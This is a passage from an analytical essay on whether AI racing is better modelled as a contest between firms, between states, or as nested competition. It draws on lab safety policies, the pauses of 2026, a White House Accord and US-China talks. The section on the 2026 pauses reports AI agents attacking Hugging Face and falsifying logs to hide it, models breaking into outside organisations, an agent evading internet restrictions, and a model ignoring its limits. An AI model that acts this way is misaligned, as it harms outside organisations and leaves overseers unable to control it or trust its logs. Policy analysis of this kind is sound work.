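All three races become more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close cuts safety to stay ahead. The two-state race also stops being tied with the six-firm race and becomes the more dangerous of the two. When every team's capability is known to all, the leader's safety equals its lead over the nearest rival divided by its enmity, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' extreme case. The average lead is larger between two states than between the top two of six firms (0.3 against 0.13), but the states' enmity is three times as high, so their leader is less safe.

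This formula's prediction also depends on which lead one measures. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's best model was 2 points ahead of OpenAI's on Epoch AI's capabilities index and 9.4 points ahead of DeepSeek's. In a model of firms, Google DeepMind would choose its safety level based on its 2-point lead over OpenAI, while in a model of states, the US would choose based on the 9.4-point lead over DeepSeek.

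### What the model leaves out

In the model, the race happens once, has one winner, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In reality, several labs release powerful AI systems within weeks of each other, and any of them could go wrong. The model also assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. Commenters in a LessWrong discussion, *ai arms race*, objected that an AI system may need some kinds of safety to work in the real world, and proposed adding a government regulator. Including either in the model would make the race look safer.

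The model doesn't account for time, which probably makes it too optimistic. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that researchers use today's AI systems to study safety, and have less time to learn from each one if better systems replace it sooner. As in Gan's model of competing labs, a race can therefore reduce safety even if no team skips a test, whether the racers are firms or states.

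The largest gap is that nobody has measured the enmity between the US and China. A careful forecaster could put it at 0.3 or 0.9 and get opposite results.

### Predictions of the three framings

Expert surveys seldom separate firms from states. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), including "competitive dynamics", defined as racing by "AI developers or state-like actors". The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that such racing would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a chance no higher than 10% with practical countermeasures in place. Different countermeasures would work on a race between companies and a race between governments, and the estimate doesn't show which ones the experts had in mind.

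The table below sets out what each framing predicts. The entries combine the models in earlier sections with the formula above.

| | Firm framing | State framing | Nested competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers haste | A rival lab's release, whether the lab is at home or abroad | Signs that the other country is catching up or arming itself | Rival releases, plus subsidies and looser rules from governments that fear falling behind |
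| What a larger American lead over China does | Little, because each American lab's nearest rivals are American | Lets the US be more careful; China may gamble or give up | Gives Washington room for stricter rules, but labs don't slow down without them |
| Whether domestic regulation works | Yes, between domestic labs | It costs the country part of its lead | Yes, up to a limit set by the lead |
| Whether voluntary pledges work | Only if labs can check on each other and respond, or if danger is high | Companies' pledges matter little, because governments decide | They are fragile, and governments may discourage them |
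| Whether a treaty works | Only if it binds the firms | Yes, while each side can detect and answer cheating | Yes, if each government can also enforce it on its own labs |

Some of these predictions overlap. Both framings can explain an American lab speeding up after a Chinese release. Events are more informative when a lab reacts to a rival from its own country, or when a company and its government want different things.

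### How OpenAI reacted to DeepSeek and Google

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, on 20 January 2025. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman called it impressive and promised to "pull up some releases". OpenAI released its o3-mini model on 31 January and a research agent called Deep Research on 2 February.

OpenAI seems to have hurried because of a competitor, but R1 doesn't fully explain the timing. Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that o3-mini would be released in about two weeks. OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research on 25 February, more than three weeks after the first customers got access. It said it had tested the agent before the launch, so the delay is evidence of late publication, not of missing tests.

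The state framing describes President Trump's reaction to R1 well. He called it a wake-up call for American industry, which shows that he saw it as part of a contest between countries. But Altman announced the faster releases himself, and he had an obvious commercial reason, since DeepSeek was giving away something OpenAI charged for.

OpenAI's response to Google later that year is a better test of the two framings. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. On 1 December, according to press reports, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He put off work on advertising and on shopping and health agents so that more people could improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later.

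OpenAI treated a better Google model as an emergency, as the firm framing predicts. If the US were one competitor, the model would have been good news for OpenAI because it widened the American lead. OpenAI responded at least as strongly as it had to R1, which fits the idea that an American lab's most pressing rivals are other American labs.

OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, said the extra staff had helped with GPT-5.2 but weren't the reason for its release date. A company usually works on a model for months, so three weeks of alarm could have moved the release only slightly. The memo was also mostly about making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. Both episodes are fairly good evidence that labs react quickly to each other, as the players did in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. They are weak evidence that labs test less as a result, because nobody outside OpenAI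 knows how much testing it would have done without rivals.

### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Some labs' safety policies depend partly on what their rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests for severe risks, has said since April 2025 that OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the change to its requirements, and judge that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully add to the danger. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause, based on the reasoning that if a rival was already creating a serious risk, Anthropic would add little to that risk by lowering its own safeguards.

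In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its policy's promise to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

These clauses fit the firm framing best, since they refer to other developers and not to countries. They also resemble strategies in a collective action problem, where each lab is careful as long as the others are. Such a clause can discourage a rival from cutting corners if the rival knows that others would follow and doesn't want that. It can also spread one lab's carelessness to all the others, and outsiders may struggle to tell which lab started it.

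How often Anthropic's new condition for a pause would hold depends on who counts as the competitor. If only China counts, American labs have a lead of perhaps six to nine months, and Anthropic could pause for some of that time. If OpenAI and Google also count, the leader is usually only weeks ahead, so the condition would almost never hold.

Competition may not be the only reason for the change. Anthropic made its promise when its models were weaker and a pause was a distant possibility. By 2026, keeping the promise could have cost it billions of dollars, and the company might have wanted more freedom even without a close rival. It is also hard to decide when safeguards are adequate, so any strict promise to stop is awkward to apply.

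### The pauses of 2026

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a safety exercise in July 2026 and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose own models had broken into outside organisations during tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

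OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, after an agent got around internet restrictions during training. It said it would stop all other training of its most capable models, and stop testing them or letting them use tools. Days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set.

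The simplest version of the firm framing doesn't predict this. In a one-off race, a lab with close rivals should keep going whatever those rivals do. But two features of the incidents made caution more attractive than in that model. First, much of the harm fell on OpenAI itself, which faced angry victims and possible lawsuits and tighter regulation. The hazard externality was therefore smaller than for a global catastrophe. Second, the incidents showed that the danger was real. The labs in Gan's model can't respond to new evidence, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, a leader gains from slowing down for a while if the danger is high enough, even when its rival never slows.

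The state framing explains the pauses less well. OpenAI paused while Trump was publicly rejecting calls for a slowdown, so the company was more cautious than the president wanted the country to be. Officials may have pressed OpenAI privately, or the company may have feared an official order like the one that had forced Anthropic to switch off two models in June. Either would point to nested competition. Technical problems are a simpler explanation for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, because customers might not buy an agent that ignores its instructions.

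The pauses lasted weeks, while Amodei thinks safety research could use a year or more. OpenAI's restraint may also have done little to slow anyone else. In Gan's model, how the other labs respond when one lab slows down a little depends on the prize. With three labs, the other two also slow down a little if the prize is worth more than three times a lab's ordinary business, and speed up if it is worth less. With four labs, the threshold is eight times. So when there are many rivals and the prize is modest, a voluntary pause can encourage them to speed up, because it improves their chance of winning.

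### Companies that asked for a common rule, and the Accord they got

If labs are stuck in a race that none of them wants, they would probably ask for a rule that binds everybody. Some people at the labs did so in 2026. In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs asked Washington to help pace the race, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026). Alberto notes that when Amodei proposed in September that labs slow down together, Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed support. Trump rejected the proposal, and Beijing attacked it.

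We need both framings to explain why rival firms would welcome a joint slowdown but Trump would not. A chief executive also risks little by supporting a proposal he expects the president to block. Altman's promise to let outside evaluators into OpenAI is better evidence than such support, because OpenAI could carry it out without anyone's permission.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company agreed to four measures:

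- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board to oversee the results.

The Accord has no penalties, doesn't require companies to publish the audits, and doesn't address speed. Gan concludes that the Accord wouldn't slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much by going faster. Better audits could make safety research more productive, but labs would respond by speeding up. For example, if safety research became 25% more productive and labs kept their speed, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. In the model, labs instead raise the share of their computing power that goes to research from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%.

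Making the four measures law, which the signatories said might make sense later, wouldn't change this result. The measures would bind every American lab, but each could still go as fast as it liked. Gan's verdict depends on labs not reacting to what the audits find. If an auditor found that a model was trying to escape, its developer might well stop, as OpenAI did after its own discoveries. The Accord could then slow a lab when it matters most, even though the ordinary incentive to race would remain.

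The Accord fits nested competition fairly well. The government dealt with companies that wanted coordination and left out a speed limit, the one element that might have lost the country its lead. But Trump may dislike regulation whatever China does, and the companies may have preferred a promise without penalties to a law with them. The companies also had a legal reason to avoid the subject of speed, because competitors who agree among themselves to slow down could break antitrust law. Gan notes that even the regular meetings on safety standards planned under the Accord may raise antitrust concerns. A speed limit set by Congress would avoid most of that problem.

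### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The US and China began arranging talks on AI during the same weeks. Officials discussed a communication channel while preparing for a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). At the summit in late September, the two leaders agreed to hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next meeting was due by November.

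The official American and Chinese texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe the same two commitments, but the American text uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese one uses "AI". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference might matter if the two governments ever had to define which systems an agreement covers.

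In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By November, he was also describing cooperation, telling an audience in New York that the two governments expected to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that neither country should have illusions about their differences.

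Judging by the Armstrong model, sharing test methods could be a good first step, though a modest one. It helps both countries find dangerous behaviour without showing which is ahead. Barnett wants governments to go further and tell each other where their major data centres are and what their unreleased models can do. That would prepare for inspections and help each government judge when restraint has become urgent. But if it revealed that the two countries were nearly level, it could make both hurry. The risk is greatest if governments share this information long before they agree on any limit.

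The incident channel is partly a response to accidents that a company can cause. Researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked how Washington would convince Beijing that it wasn't a deliberate attack if American AI agents got into sensitive Chinese systems. Chinese officials might reasonably assume that the American government was responsible. A testing failure at one firm could then become a crisis between two states, which neither the firm framing nor the state framing would predict alone.

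The channel also works only if governments know what their companies are doing. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to make major AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. Without a reporting requirement, OpenAI or a Chinese lab preparing to sell shares might prefer to keep quiet about an embarrassing failure.

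A treaty that limits AI development is much further away. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that one was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He thought Trump was willing to talk because Trump was confident that the US was ahead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told VOA that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Both views fit the state framing, as does Gan's finding that agreements between two countries run out of time sooner when the countries are more alike. But trade may explain the talks as much as AI does. The same summit produced tariff cuts and extended a trade truce, and a new dialogue is easy for two leaders to announce.

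Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described a warm meeting despite continuing disputes over chips.

One of those disputes was three days old. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres outside China. Exporters now need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the US. The rule took effect on the day the two leaders met, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

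A single national actor could sensibly reduce the risk of accidents while holding back its rival. But American officials were arguing with each other. Trump had put off tougher limits, saying he didn't want to insult China just before his visit. Bessent complained that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict some of Nvidia's chips, although he was also the official promoting the AI dialogue. This looks more like Allison's model of officials bargaining over policy than one government carrying out a plan. Knowing which department was winning the argument would probably help more in forecasting the next chip rule, and with it the speed of Chinese labs, than knowing how far ahead American models were.
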